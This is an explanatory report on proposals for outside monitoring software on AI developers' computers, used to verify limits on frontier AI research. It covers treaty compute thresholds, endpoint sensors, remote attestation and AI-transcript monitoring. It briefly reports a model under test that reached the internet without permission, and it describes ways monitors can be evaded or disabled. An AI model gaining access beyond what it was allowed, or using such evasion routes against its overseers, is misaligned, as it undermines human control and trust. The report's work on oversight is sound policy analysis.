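# Mandatory monitoring software on AI developers' machines: feasibility, privacy costs and evasion

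## What is mandatory monitoring software for AI developers?

Mandatory monitoring software for AI developers is software that a government, treaty body or other outside party would require on the computers people use to build artificial intelligence, to detect forbidden or unreported work. It is still only a proposal. The closest thing to a published version is in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley. The paper describes 28 ways that countries could check on one another after agreeing to stop certain AI research. One is "employee-monitoring software" on the work devices of the organisations and researchers most likely to break the agreement, overseen by inspectors from outside the company.

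"Snoopware" is an informal, disapproving word for software like this. A person being monitored might use it for a program that the company installing it considers security software. The word has no technical definition and isn't specific to AI. Computer Hope's *Spyware*, a dictionary-style entry, gives it as another name for spyware, meaning a program that someone installs on purpose to see what a computer's other users are doing. *Spyware*, a glossary entry from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, extends "spyware" to commercial programs that track how employees or students use computers. Scher uses neither word.

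In this report, the monitor is the software or device that collects evidence about how a machine is used, and the overseer is whoever receives its reports.

### The machines involved

A development system is everything people use to build an AI model, and a project moves through its layers in a fairly regular order. A researcher with an idea for a better way to train models starts at a workstation, which is a laptop or desktop, by reading, taking notes, messaging colleagues and producing some code. The researcher may now write little of that code by hand and instead describe the experiment to an AI coding agent, a program that writes, runs and corrects code with little supervision. The code then goes into a code store, a shared archive that keeps every version and records who changed what. Next, a job scheduler queues everyone's experiments and gives each one a share of the AI chips in a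 data centre. The chips do the arithmetic, and the researcher gets back logs and graphs. If the idea works on a few chips, the researcher asks for more, and if it keeps working, it may end up in the company's next big model.

AI developers use chips for training and inference. Training builds or changes a model by running large amounts of data through it. Inference runs a finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) divides a model's life into design, training, enhancement (adjusting a model after its main training) and deployment, and identifies training as the part of development that needs the most computing. Design mostly means making choices, such as how many layers the network will have and which data it will learn from, and a person can do much of that on a laptop or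 a whiteboard.

Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. They often measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, where one H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 AI chip. Scher cites a study by Peter Barnett, a colleague at the same institute, of the technical innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had come up with around half of those innovations using less than 8 H100-equivalents, or around 10^21 FLOP in total. An H100 performs very roughly 10^15 operations a second, so eight of them would take about a day and a half to do that much arithmetic.

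Telemetry is the set of measurements a machine reports about itself, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. It shows how hard a chip is working, but an observer has to infer what the chip is working on. A monitor on a workstation would instead collect data such as files, messages and records of which programs the user ran. Monitoring AI chips and monitoring developers' computers are therefore separate problems, and researchers have spent far more effort on the chips. Scher points to a wide array of earlier work on checking what chips are doing, but the same paper's entry on employee-monitoring software is four sentences long and does not specify what data the software would collect.

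A coding agent may take its instructions from a workstation, but the model behind it usually runs on chips in a data centre, so part of the research now happens there. Scher therefore lists another mechanism, running automated classifiers over the content of inference (prompts, tool use and outputs) to spot an AI that is doing restricted research.

### Who watches, and who is watched

Employers already monitor work computers. Scher lists the kinds of program they use: data loss prevention software, which looks for confidential files leaving the company; endpoint detection and response, which looks for signs of a break-in; and logs of what users do in particular applications. Government offices that handle secrets run similar tools. All of these serve the machine's owner, who wants them to work. An employer's monitor can catch an engineer who breaks the company's rules, but it is not much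 use when the company itself is breaking the rules, because the company controls the monitor and reads its reports first.

This is why there is interest in having outsiders do the monitoring. The mildest option is an auditor. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, a Commerce Department official would license and oversee independent verification organisations, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). A national regulator could go further. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would create a cabinet-level agency to monitor the most advanced systems for dangerous capabilities at every stage of their life. A rival state, or a treaty body acting for several of them, has the least reason to take anyone's word, as in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that Scher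 co-wrote. But a rival state is also the party that a company and its government least want reading engineers' files. I expect most of the political difficulty to come from this conflict between making the reports trustworthy and making the monitoring tolerable.

The narrowest group that could be monitored is the staff of the few frontier companies, which build the most capable models. According to the draft treaty's notes, the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. Scher's estimates of the relevant population range from thousands to tens of millions if every software engineer is included, with tens of thousands as a reasonable overall figure.

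Monitoring could also cover a wider group, the companies and academics who rent chips from cloud providers. Sastry and colleagues consider requiring providers to report how much computing their customers use for training, and monitoring workloads by methods that protect privacy. The provider would do the monitoring, so customers would not have to install anything on their laptops. Cloud providers already offer tools that detect unauthorised cryptocurrency mining, which Scher treats as a similar practice.

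The widest group is everyone with a capable computer, and even people who favour strict controls would rather not monitor all of them. Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale computing, but the eight-chip figure makes that exemption a problem. Eight H100s are more than an ordinary consumer owns, yet Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. A scheme that covers only declared companies and large data centres would miss a good deal of early-stage research, except where the researchers work for a declared company.

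### The reasons for it

One argument is that developers' own reports can be false or omit important information. This argument has political support in the United States. In her office's announcement of the planned SAFE AI Act, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Representative Sara Jacobs said, "No industry gets to police itself." In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Nat Purser, of a research institute that wants compulsory audits for frontier developers, says that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that it is getting harder to understand why they act as they do. If so, even an honest company could file an inaccurate report.

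This is a good argument for outside checks, but it does not by itself justify monitoring software on people's computers. The SAFE AI Act outline addresses the same worry with safety frameworks, incident reporting and government oversight. Anyone who wants compulsory monitoring software has to show that it would catch something those measures would miss.

The second argument is that some dangerous work may leave no public trace. A new data centre is large and uses a lot of power, whereas a better training algorithm is a few pages of code. Scher argues for restricting research because limits on chips alone would not stop progress, since better algorithms and data would keep improving what existing chips can do. Research does leave private traces, though, because it is hard to do without writing down ideas and experiments. Monitoring software on a workstation or code store would look for those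 records.

How much this matters depends on how far an idea can get without large experiments. Scher notes that many ideas that do well in small tests fail at scale, so anyone trying to advance the frontier would eventually need more chips and become easier to detect. Researchers disagree about how much limited computing power slows AI research. If it slows research a lot, monitoring chips may be mostly sufficient, and the case for monitoring laptops is weaker.

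Automation complicates both arguments. AI systems are easy to copy and harder to find than human researchers, which makes secret research easier to staff. But closely monitoring an AI agent raises fewer moral and legal objections than closely monitoring a person. As agents take over more of the work, an overseer might learn most of what it wants from their records without monitoring employees' machines.

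### How the idea developed

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) made an early call to look into monitoring in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which grew out of a workshop at Oxford. The 26 authors included Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now chief executive of Anthropic. They asked when it might be "feasible and appropriate" to monitor inputs to AI such as hardware, talent, code and data, using the regimes that track fissile material and chemical plants as models. They thought computing hardware was the obvious candidate and noted that nobody was running a major public effort to survey it.

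They posed this as a question and raised doubts about it. They asked whether a survey should count video game consoles, which held a large share of the world's computing power but played little part in AI, and whether publicly ranking who had the most computing power would encourage a wasteful race. Elsewhere they compared AI to cryptography, which also consists of algorithms that run on ordinary machines and have many legitimate uses. Governments had struggled to control cryptography through export rules, and the authors thought AI policy should perhaps avoid that path, or take it very cautiously.

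Seven years later the question had become a list of tools. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, set out what governments would need in order to stop dangerous AI work, and graded the technology for each item. "High" means no technical hurdles remain, "medium" means that real-world use would take significant effort, and "low" means that not even a working prototype exists. The grades are preliminary estimates. These are the items that bear most directly on monitoring developers:

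| Option | What it would involve | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Required reporting | Developers disclose what their models can do | High |
| Tracking personnel | Following key researchers' location and affiliation | High |
| Data-centre controls | Outside measurements of chip activity, limits on connections, kill-switches | High |
| In-house auditors | Audit teams inside the company, as in finance | Medium |
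| Surveillance of research activities | Monitoring researchers' computers and work | Medium |
| Automated auditors | AI systems that check AI development for prohibited work | Low |
| Hardware-enabled mechanisms | Functions built into or attached to chips that report on or restrict their use | Low |
| Software monitoring of chips | Analysing the code that chips run | Low |
| Consumer computers | Limits on sales, and possibly compulsory monitoring of some hardware | Low |

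Surveillance of researchers' computers gets a better grade than software monitoring of chips, even though there is much more research on chips, probably because employee-monitoring products already exist and chip monitors mostly do not. The better grade is only slightly reassuring, because a product that spots a leaked file may be very bad at spotting a forbidden experiment. For chips, Barnett and colleagues warn that software may be easier to subvert than other methods. They also hope to exempt consumer computers, unless capable models have already spread widely or dangerous work comes to need very little computing.

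Automated auditors are the most interesting option for privacy, since an AI system could in principle read everything and report only the violations. Scher's 2026 paper describes AI review of a company's code, experiment logs and research documents, and ranks it first among twelve mechanisms for declared organisations. Human auditors stationed in the company rank second, and employee-monitoring software ranks third. The ranking is informal, but it suggests that even the main proponent of monitoring work devices would use other tools first.

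### What exists now

As of early December 2026, no US federal law requires monitoring software on AI developers' computers. The accord that leading AI companies signed with President Trump in September is voluntary and relies on internal and external auditors. The executive order of 2 June is also voluntary, and MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that it expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance of new models. The article also describes a bill, the American AI Security Act, that would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a model before release, along with information about its training and safety tests. These reviews would not cover the machines used to build the model.

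The Chip Security Act, the measure nearest to becoming law, would require exported AI chips to carry a "chip security mechanism". *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes committee text that defines this broadly enough to include software, firmware (the low-level code built into a device), hardware or periodic on-site audits. The mechanism is meant to show whether someone has diverted a chip to a forbidden country, so a chip could pass the test while running any experiment. Congress has yet to pass the bill, but its leaders have agreed to attach it to the annual defence package (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*).

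The evidence is less direct for the rest of the world. Scher looked for precedents for every mechanism in the catalogue, and in June 2026 described outside inspectors overseeing the monitoring of researchers' devices as "a novel addition to existing practice". That makes it unlikely that any government had such a rule by then, but only a country-by-country check, especially of the European Union and China, could confirm this.

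## What would the software have to recognise?

A monitor can only flag what someone has described in terms a machine can check, such as "more than 10^22 operations" rather than "dangerous AI research". An overseer might want to catch a large training run, a run split into parts, small experiments, research on a forbidden method, or an idea that exists only in someone's head or notes. These get harder to define in roughly that order. The evidence is also found in different places, starting with the data centre, then the job scheduler and code store, and finally the workstation and whiteboard.

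*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is a good case to work through because it includes specific numbers and a list of restricted research. It describes the numbers as best guesses that would need more study.

### The agreement's thresholds

The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Anyone planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to report it in advance, give an international technical body supervised access to the code and data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Post-training, meaning further training of an existing model, has a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had openly released many of them. Governments can't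 recall the released models, so the post-training limit is meant to stop people from substantially improving them.

These limits are low by current standards. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The limits use the number of operations as a proxy for what a model can do, because nobody can confidently predict that before training it.

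The draft would also require any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared, monitored facility. Chips count as one cluster if they share a location, if the links between machines total more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together over a network. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares a cluster of that size to one a well-funded university lab might own.

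### A large training run

A big run is the easiest target to define, because its size can be calculated by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the hours they ran and the share of that speed they achieved. Such a run uses a lot of electricity, gives off heat, sends heavy traffic between chips and occupies the job scheduler for weeks. The workstation holds very little of this evidence, perhaps only the command that started the run and the graphs that came back, so software on laptops would add little.

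A simple definition doesn't guarantee that anyone will find the run. The draft says that data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide and that intelligence services can probably locate those with around 10,000. It describes detection as uncertain at 1,000 and says the search would probably become quite difficult below 100. Even at a known site, an overseer has to tell training from inference, which is a separate technical problem.

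A worked example shows how the chip limit and the FLOP limits fit together. The draft rates an H100 at 990 trillion operations per second in FP16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits. That is about 1% below the usual round figure of 10^15. Sixteen H100s could do 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second at full speed, but real training is slower. Assuming 40% of full speed, they would do about 6.3 × 10^15. The draft's own estimate is higher because it assumes 50% use and 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast. The draft counts 8-bit operations at full value, so training in that format also reaches the FLOP limits sooner.

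| Total computing | 16-bit numbers, 40% use | 8-bit numbers, 50% use |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP (monitoring begins) | 18 days | 7.3 days |
| 10^23 FLOP (post-training ban) | 6 months | 73 days |
| 10^24 FLOP (ban on all training) | 5 years | 2 years |

Both columns ignore memory and the speed of the links between chips, which could slow a large model down further.

The paper accepts that someone with an undeclared cluster could pass 10^22 FLOP, and relies on 10^24 being impractical. The row for 10^23 is more of a problem for its argument, because a group with sixteen chips and an openly released model could break the post-training ban in between ten weeks and six months, on hardware that the draft leaves unmonitored.

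### A run in parts

Applying the rule is still arithmetic when a developer splits a run across clusters, but the monitor has to know which jobs to add together. If ten clusters of sixteen H100s could cooperate without any loss, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in six months instead of the five years one cluster would take, and software on any one machine would detect only a permitted cluster.

The evidence that separate parts belong to one training run is in what connects them. Inside a company, one job saves a half-trained model and the next loads it, which shows up in storage and in the scheduler's records. Between sites, the connection is network traffic. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, suggests that internet providers could look for data-transfer patterns typical of distributed training, though he thinks competent adversaries might get around this. The draft's limit of 25 gigabits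 per second serves a similar purpose, since ordinary internet connections are slower than that.

### Small experiments

Algorithmic research, the search for ways to get more capability out of the same amount of computing, is the hard case for any monitor, partly because so much of it can be done on very little hardware. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, the source of the eight-chip figure, catalogued 36 innovations and added up the computing each original paper reported. The transformer, the network design underlying almost all current language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight older chips. The sixteen H100s in the example above would do that much computing in under two hours.

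Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no operations. Several of these were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so the inventors didn't have to train a model to check that it still learned. They did need hardware. One of the nine, ZeRO, a method for spreading a model across many chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s. A detector that looks for training runs would miss this work, although a rule about cluster size might catch some of it.

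These figures could be too low because Barnett counted only published experiments, which leaves out failed attempts, much of the later testing at scale, and unpublished work at closed companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. They could also overstate the computation required, because the inventors had plenty of chips and little reason to economise. Among innovations that needed a meaningful number of operations, the total rose about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued to 2028, the typical innovation would use around 10^24 FLOP and the typical hardware would be about 1,000 H100s, which would make the research much easier to notice.

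AI agents can now run small experiments in bulk. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left a coding agent to work on a small language model for two days. It ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that shortened training, and the same changes gave an 11% speed-up on a somewhat larger model. In a later test with newer models and no internet access, Prime Intellect, a company that develops decentralised training, found that none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method and that the most successful techniques all resembled published ones. That is mildly reassuring about secret breakthroughs, but many small improvements together also make training cheaper.

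At a company that has declared itself, this work leaves records of short jobs in the scheduler, new versions in the code repository, and logs and graphs on a workstation. An outsider would probably miss an undeclared eight-chip cluster.

There is serious evidence that small experiments matter less than this implies. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed well-known improvements one at a time from a small model and found that most had increased efficiency less than twofold. Even after adding estimates from other research, they could explain a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale. Most of the rest appears to come from a few changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training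 run. For example, the transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM, the design it replaced, was 7.9-fold at one performance level and 29-fold at a more demanding one.

According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a researcher has to test a scale-dependent algorithm at many scales to learn how useful it is. Small tests have misled the field before. An influential 2020 recipe for balancing model size against training data was wrong, partly because the researchers had used small models. A secret team with eight chips might therefore fail to recognise a good idea.

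But the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues were tiny, ranging from 10^13 to 10^18 FLOP, according to the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Sixteen H100s would finish a run of 10^18 FLOP in under three minutes. The transformer's growing advantage was already visible at that size to people who knew where to look. The claim that the pattern continues up to 10^23 FLOP depends on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude.

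### Research on a forbidden method

The draft agreement restricts four kinds of research:

- better ways of training general-purpose AI that would "significantly" raise capabilities or "dramatically" reduce the computing needed
- distributed training methods that would allow development outside monitored facilities, or that people design to evade the thresholds
- advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components
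- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

An international office would sort restricted research into "controlled" work, which it would monitor, and "banned" work. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain legal.

Software would have trouble applying the words "significantly" and "dramatically", because they describe the result of an experiment, and the software checks the code before anyone knows the result. Suppose an engineer changes a few dozen lines of the optimiser, the rule that adjusts a model during training. The new code could be used to train a tumour detector or a general-purpose chatbot, and it might halve the computing needed, save nothing, or help only in very large runs. Scher makes a related point about asking researchers to register their plans in advance: the downstream effects of research are inherently hard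 to predict.

A broader rule would be easier to automate because software could apply it with less judgement. If Anyone Builds It's *Restricted Research*, a sister version of the same article, covers any improvement to frontier training methods that raises capability or efficiency, all AI research outside machine learning, and any training method designed for consumer hardware. Software enforcing this rule would also flag an engineer who found a slightly cheaper way to train a customer-service bot, if the method also worked for frontier models.

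The agreement's better answer is a whitelist, under which training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques that the international body had approved. A program has some chance of recognising whether a technique is on a list, which is easier than judging whether it is dangerous. But about half of Barnett's innovations needed no more than a tenth of the threshold. A whitelist can stop a company from using a forbidden discovery in a large monitored run, but it won't reveal that someone has made the discovery.

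Improvements in training data would be even harder to police. Epoch AI's newsletter argues that much of what people call algorithmic progress is really better training data, such as carefully filtered text or text written by stronger models. Someone could make that kind of progress without writing unusual training code. Scher suggests limiting AI-generated training data as one possible rule, but concedes that data improvements are difficult to define and detect.

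### An idea in someone's head or notes

An idea leaves a trace only if someone writes it down, in a notebook, a message to a colleague or a prompt to an AI assistant. Ideas are the only target for which a workstation would be the main source of evidence, and also the only one with no rule that a machine could check. The agreement bans teaching, publishing or sharing banned research, so a document could itself be a violation that software could search for. But a warning about a forbidden method, or an engineer's notes on a paper from 2024, can contain the same words and equations as instructions for using the method. Scher observes that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge. One might be short enough to state in a sentence, and a researcher might never type it.

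The draft does not propose software for this. It suggests interviews with researchers and auditors inside high-risk organisations, and concedes that a project on a new kind of AI might involve only a few people and ordinary hardware.

### Would a cap on computing be enough?

If research is so hard to recognise, perhaps governments should limit computing instead. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, argues for such limits in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*. He would cap the computing behind any AI output at 10^27 FLOP and the speed of any system at 10^20 FLOP per second. He writes that this wouldn't require "privacy-shattering surveillance", because so few companies make and supply the relevant chips that only a handful would have to cooperate. He says oversight could be limited to telemetry, with no direct access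 to data or models, and anyone could inspect the software to confirm this.

For now the arithmetic is on his side. Sixteen H100s at 40% use would need about 5,000 years to reach 10^27 FLOP, so there is no reason to search laptops for a run that size. But a cap limits computing, and the danger comes from capability. The computing needed for a given capability keeps falling, and estimates of how fast vary enormously:

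- The 22,000-fold estimate that Gundlach and colleagues examined comes from a 2024 study of language models, which found that the requirement halved every 8.4 months, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports. That is a little under threefold a year.
- Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. Its author warns that the guess might be different on another day.
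- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the cheapest model yet to reach each level of capability. The headline figure depends on subjective weights, and the median across levels is about sixteenfold.

Gundlach and colleagues report the lowest figure, a gain of less than 100-fold in eleven years for small runs, or no more than about 1.5-fold a year.

The table converts these rates into time. The middle column gives the time until the agreement's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, lowered each year to keep the same level of assurance, would reach one consumer PC. It uses MIRI's figure that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. The right-hand column gives the time until 16 H100s could do in one year what takes 10^27 FLOP today.

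| Yearly fall in computing needed | Limit shrinks to one PC | 10^27 FLOP run fits on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× (Gundlach and colleagues, upper limit) | 10 to 13 years | 21 years |
| 3× (2024 study, rounded) | 3.5 to 4.6 years | 8 years |
| 10× (Epoch AI) | about 2 years | under 4 years |
| 60× (MIRI) | about 1 year | 2 years |

These are extrapolations, and faster chips would shorten all of them. Aguirre expects that better hardware would extend the cap to smaller clusters and eventually single chips, and that better algorithms might force the cap down or make computing largely irrelevant.

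The middle column explains why the agreement restricts research. Using the threefold rate, the agreement concludes that, without research limits, ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous and monitoring data centres would no longer be enough. It describes monitoring consumer computers as doubtful in practice and, whether or not it would work, "certainly not morally desirable". It therefore restricts the research of a few thousand specialists to avoid having to monitor everyone else.

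Whether a cap can work without those restrictions depends mostly on whether Gundlach and colleagues are right. If most gains from better algorithms appear only in large runs, a cap on computing also limits those gains, and Aguirre's plan might hold for a couple of decades. But their work doesn't measure gains from post-training, and it excludes gains from better data as too uncertain. Epoch AI's newsletter also reports that capabilities have improved over the past year without much growth in training computing, which is hard to explain if scale accounts for nearly everything. The slowest row is therefore probably too optimistic. Barnett also concluded from his catalogue that caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

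So a cap removes the need for broad surveillance for some years, probably fewer than ten, and the case for monitoring research in the meantime is that it could extend that period. Barnett thinks that governing AI through computing would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Monitors on AI companies' workstations would then be of little use, because the person training the model might not work for an AI company.

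## How would it work on a developer's own computer?

For now, most of the people able to advance frontier AI work for AI companies, which already run security software on their staff's laptops. Anthropic's *Risk Report: February 2026* describes monitoring systems on its servers and employees' devices, some built in-house and some from vendors, aimed mainly at outside hackers and malicious insiders. A compulsory monitor would probably be adapted from systems like these.

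### From installation to review

With a typical endpoint detection and response product, the IT department installs a small program called a sensor on every laptop before issuing it. The sensor runs with system privileges, which give it more rights than the laptop's user has, and part of it often sits in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Other programs have to go through the kernel to start, open a file or make a network connection, so a sensor there can record all three. An ordinary user can't switch it off.

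Most of these records describe activity without copying its content. A typical record gives the time, the program that started, the program that launched it and the command the user typed. If an engineer runs a script called train.py, the sensor records the script's name but usually not its code.

The sensor then sends its records to a server. In the commercial product described in *Carbon Filter* (2024), the server applies behavioural rules written by experts, adds context, and produces alerts. If it recognises a known malicious program, it can tell the sensor to shut the program down. Analysts read the alerts and search the stored records for anything related. Products for managing employees rather than catching hackers may also take screenshots or log keystrokes.

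An overseer could reuse nearly all of this machinery but would need new rules. Security companies can write rules for malware because they have collected many samples of it, and there is no comparable collection of forbidden AI experiments.

### What each record would show

| Record | What it would reveal about AI work | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Programs and commands | Someone sending a job to the cluster or starting a small run on the laptop | What the script does |
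| Files opened or changed | Who edited the training code, when, and whether they copied it to a USB stick | Whether the edit was a new algorithm or a bug fix, unless the software also copies the contents |
| Network traffic | Connections to a rented cluster or an outside AI service, and how much data moved | The content, which is normally encrypted |
| Screenshots | Notes, messages and graphs as they appeared to the user | Anything on screen between captures |
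| Keystrokes | Notes, messages and prompts to AI assistants | Pasted text, dictation and code that an agent wrote |

The intrusive records at the bottom of the table would therefore help most with small experiments and written-down ideas. The records in the top three rows would mostly help an investigator who already suspected someone.

Developers often use a laptop only to connect to a server, where they do their work. The engineer opens one connection in the morning and uses it all day, so the sensor on the laptop records a single long connection. To follow the work, the overseer would need sensors on the servers too. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) lists the log sources that make this possible. A sensor inside each job records the programs the job launches, the files it opens and the connections it makes. A separate log records the models that AI chips load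 and the telemetry from training and inference. Together, these logs would connect a person's command to what the chips did afterwards, which records from the laptop or the chips alone can't do.

Some companies also control which programs can run. Anthropic lets only pre-approved software run on employees' devices, and only approved devices can log in to systems that hold its models. This would stop an employee from installing a tool to disable the monitor. It would do less to stop a forbidden experiment, because developers need approved programs such as Python, which will run any script.

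### Who controls the machine

Whoever controls a computer can control what the software on it records. An engineer with full administrative rights could hide files from the monitoring software by loading code that runs at a lower level of the system, or could run the monitoring software inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer) and work outside it. Companies deal with this by not giving staff those rights.

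An outside overseer can't rely on that, because the company keeps those rights. It could leave some laptops off the list, switch off a rule, or install a modified version that sends clean reports, and the overseer would receive the same stream of records in every case.

The usual remedy relies on a small protected chip called a trusted platform module. Windows 11 requires one, so most recent business laptops already have one. Critics have long objected that this technology protects a computer against its own owner, which is the property an overseer wants. The remedy works in three steps.

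1. **Protected chip.** The chip holds a secret signing key that software on the computer can't read out. It also has registers, which are small memory slots that software can add to but can't set to a value of its choosing.
2. **Measured start-up.** As the computer starts, each piece of software computes a hash of the next piece before running it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single character of the input changes. The chip combines each fingerprint with what the register already holds: new value = hash(old value followed by new fingerprint). The final value therefore depends on every piece of software in the chain and on their order. If the monitor's kernel component is in the chain, altering it changes the result.
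3. **Remote attestation.** The overseer sends the computer a fresh random number. The chip signs that number together with its register values and sends them back. The overseer checks the signature against a certificate for that chip, checks that the random number is the one it just sent, and compares the register values with a list of approved ones.

A valid attestation proves that a chip with a recognised key signed those register values after the overseer sent its number. To conclude that the approved monitor started up on that computer, the overseer has to assume that the first piece of start-up code was trustworthy and that nobody tampered with the chip or its connection to the processor. Someone with physical access and the right equipment can sometimes tamper with the chip or the connection.

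Several things remain unproved even if those assumptions hold:

- That the monitor is still working properly. An attacker who exploits a bug after start-up can alter software in memory without changing the registers.
- That the monitor is any good. The fingerprint shows which version is running, and the overseer still has to inspect that version's code.
- That the permitted programs are doing permitted things. An attestation covers the software that started the machine, and a developer writes and runs new code all day.
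- That the developer is using this computer. A valid statement from one laptop says nothing about a second laptop next to it.

The last gap is the most serious for AI research. Attestation can show an overseer that 5,000 registered laptops are running the right software, but not that those are the only laptops. The overseer would need something else to establish that, such as a rule that company systems accept logins only from attested machines. Even that rule wouldn't cover work done entirely outside company systems, which is an evasion problem.

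The list of approved values would also need continuous maintenance, since each update to the operating system or the monitor can change the result. The overseer would also need to know which chip is in which laptop. One version of attestation proves that a chip is genuine without revealing which chip it is, but an overseer trying to account for every laptop could not use it.

### The experience of online games

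Online games are the closest large test of monitoring people's own computers. Game companies install anti-cheat software on players' machines to catch cheats such as programs that aim automatically or show opponents through walls. The players own and fully control the machines, and some badly want to deceive the software.

Game companies responded by moving their software into the kernel. *If It Looks Like a Rootkit and Deceives Like a Rootkit* (Dorner and Klausner, 2024) compared the four most common kernel-level systems with rootkits, malware that hides deep in an operating system. Using existing criteria for classifying rootkits, it found that two of the four, FACEIT Anti-Cheat and Vanguard, clearly behaved like rootkits. *A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating* (2025) describes the features behind this finding. Both systems load a kernel component when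 the computer starts, aggressively protect themselves against interference, extensively scan other programs and continuously log hardware identifiers. They also make players turn on certain security settings, such as Secure Boot, which blocks unapproved software at start-up.

The review reports that kernel anti-cheat drivers score 3 out of 4 for resisting tampering and 2 out of 4 for avoiding intrusion under one rating framework. These are expert ratings, so they don't measure what share of cheaters the software catches. Counts of banned accounts wouldn't measure that either, because nobody knows how many cheaters the companies failed to ban.

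Cheating has nevertheless continued. One well-known method is to run the cheat on a second computer, using a card installed in the gaming PC to copy the game's memory to it. The anti-cheat software may detect the card, but it can't inspect the second computer.

AI developers could evade monitoring more easily than gamers can evade anti-cheat software. A cheater eventually has to play on the monitored computer, so the cheat must have some effect there, such as suspiciously good aim, whereas a developer could do forbidden work entirely on another machine. Forbidden work would also be harder to recognise than cheating. An anti-cheat program protects one game whose normal behaviour the company knows precisely, but a research monitor would have to judge experiments that nobody has run before.

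An overseer would have more leverage over developers than a game company has over players, because developers depend on their employer's chips and code and have jobs to lose, while a banned player can often open a new account. Game companies can also look for cheating in gameplay data that the player can't easily edit, though the review rates these statistical and machine-learning methods poorly for ease of implementation and for how well they suit different games. An AI company's code store and job scheduler would provide similar data, which an overseer might reasonably trust more than data from any laptop.

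### Logging AI coding agents

Developers at leading AI companies type less and less of their own code. Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merges into its production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). OpenAI (2026) reported that by mid-August, agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every human workday.

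Agents are much easier to record than people because every instruction, command and result passes as text through the servers that run the model. A company can store the full transcript without installing anything on a laptop, and another AI model can read it.

Anthropic has published the most detail about this kind of monitoring. In February, an AI monitor checked at least 10% of the code edits and commands made by the company's main coding agent, for more than 90% of employees. It raised about 10,000 flags a week. Other models removed common false alarms and summarised the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and around 20 full transcripts a week. A fairly small minority of staff had opted out, some because they used the agent with customers' data, which the monitor couldn't yet protect well enough.

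By April the system had grown. One monitor read all the written reasoning that the most common agent tools produced for most internal users. Another read a 25% sample of those tools' consequential actions, together with the prompts behind them. For less common tools the sample was 0.2%. People read about 50 transcripts a week. In the same document, Anthropic acknowledged that the setup missed some agent use and that there were "some simple ways to disable monitoring".

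OpenAI uses a different check, in which a second agent approves or denies a coding agent's attempts to act outside its restricted workspace (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, 2026).

Complete transcripts are useful even if nobody reads them at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* describes how the company searched its stored records for cases where a model under test had reached the open internet without permission. It found four, including one from January that it had not discovered until August. An overseer that learned of a new forbidden method could likewise search old transcripts for anyone who had already tried it. Workstation logs that recorded only the names of scripts would not allow such a search.

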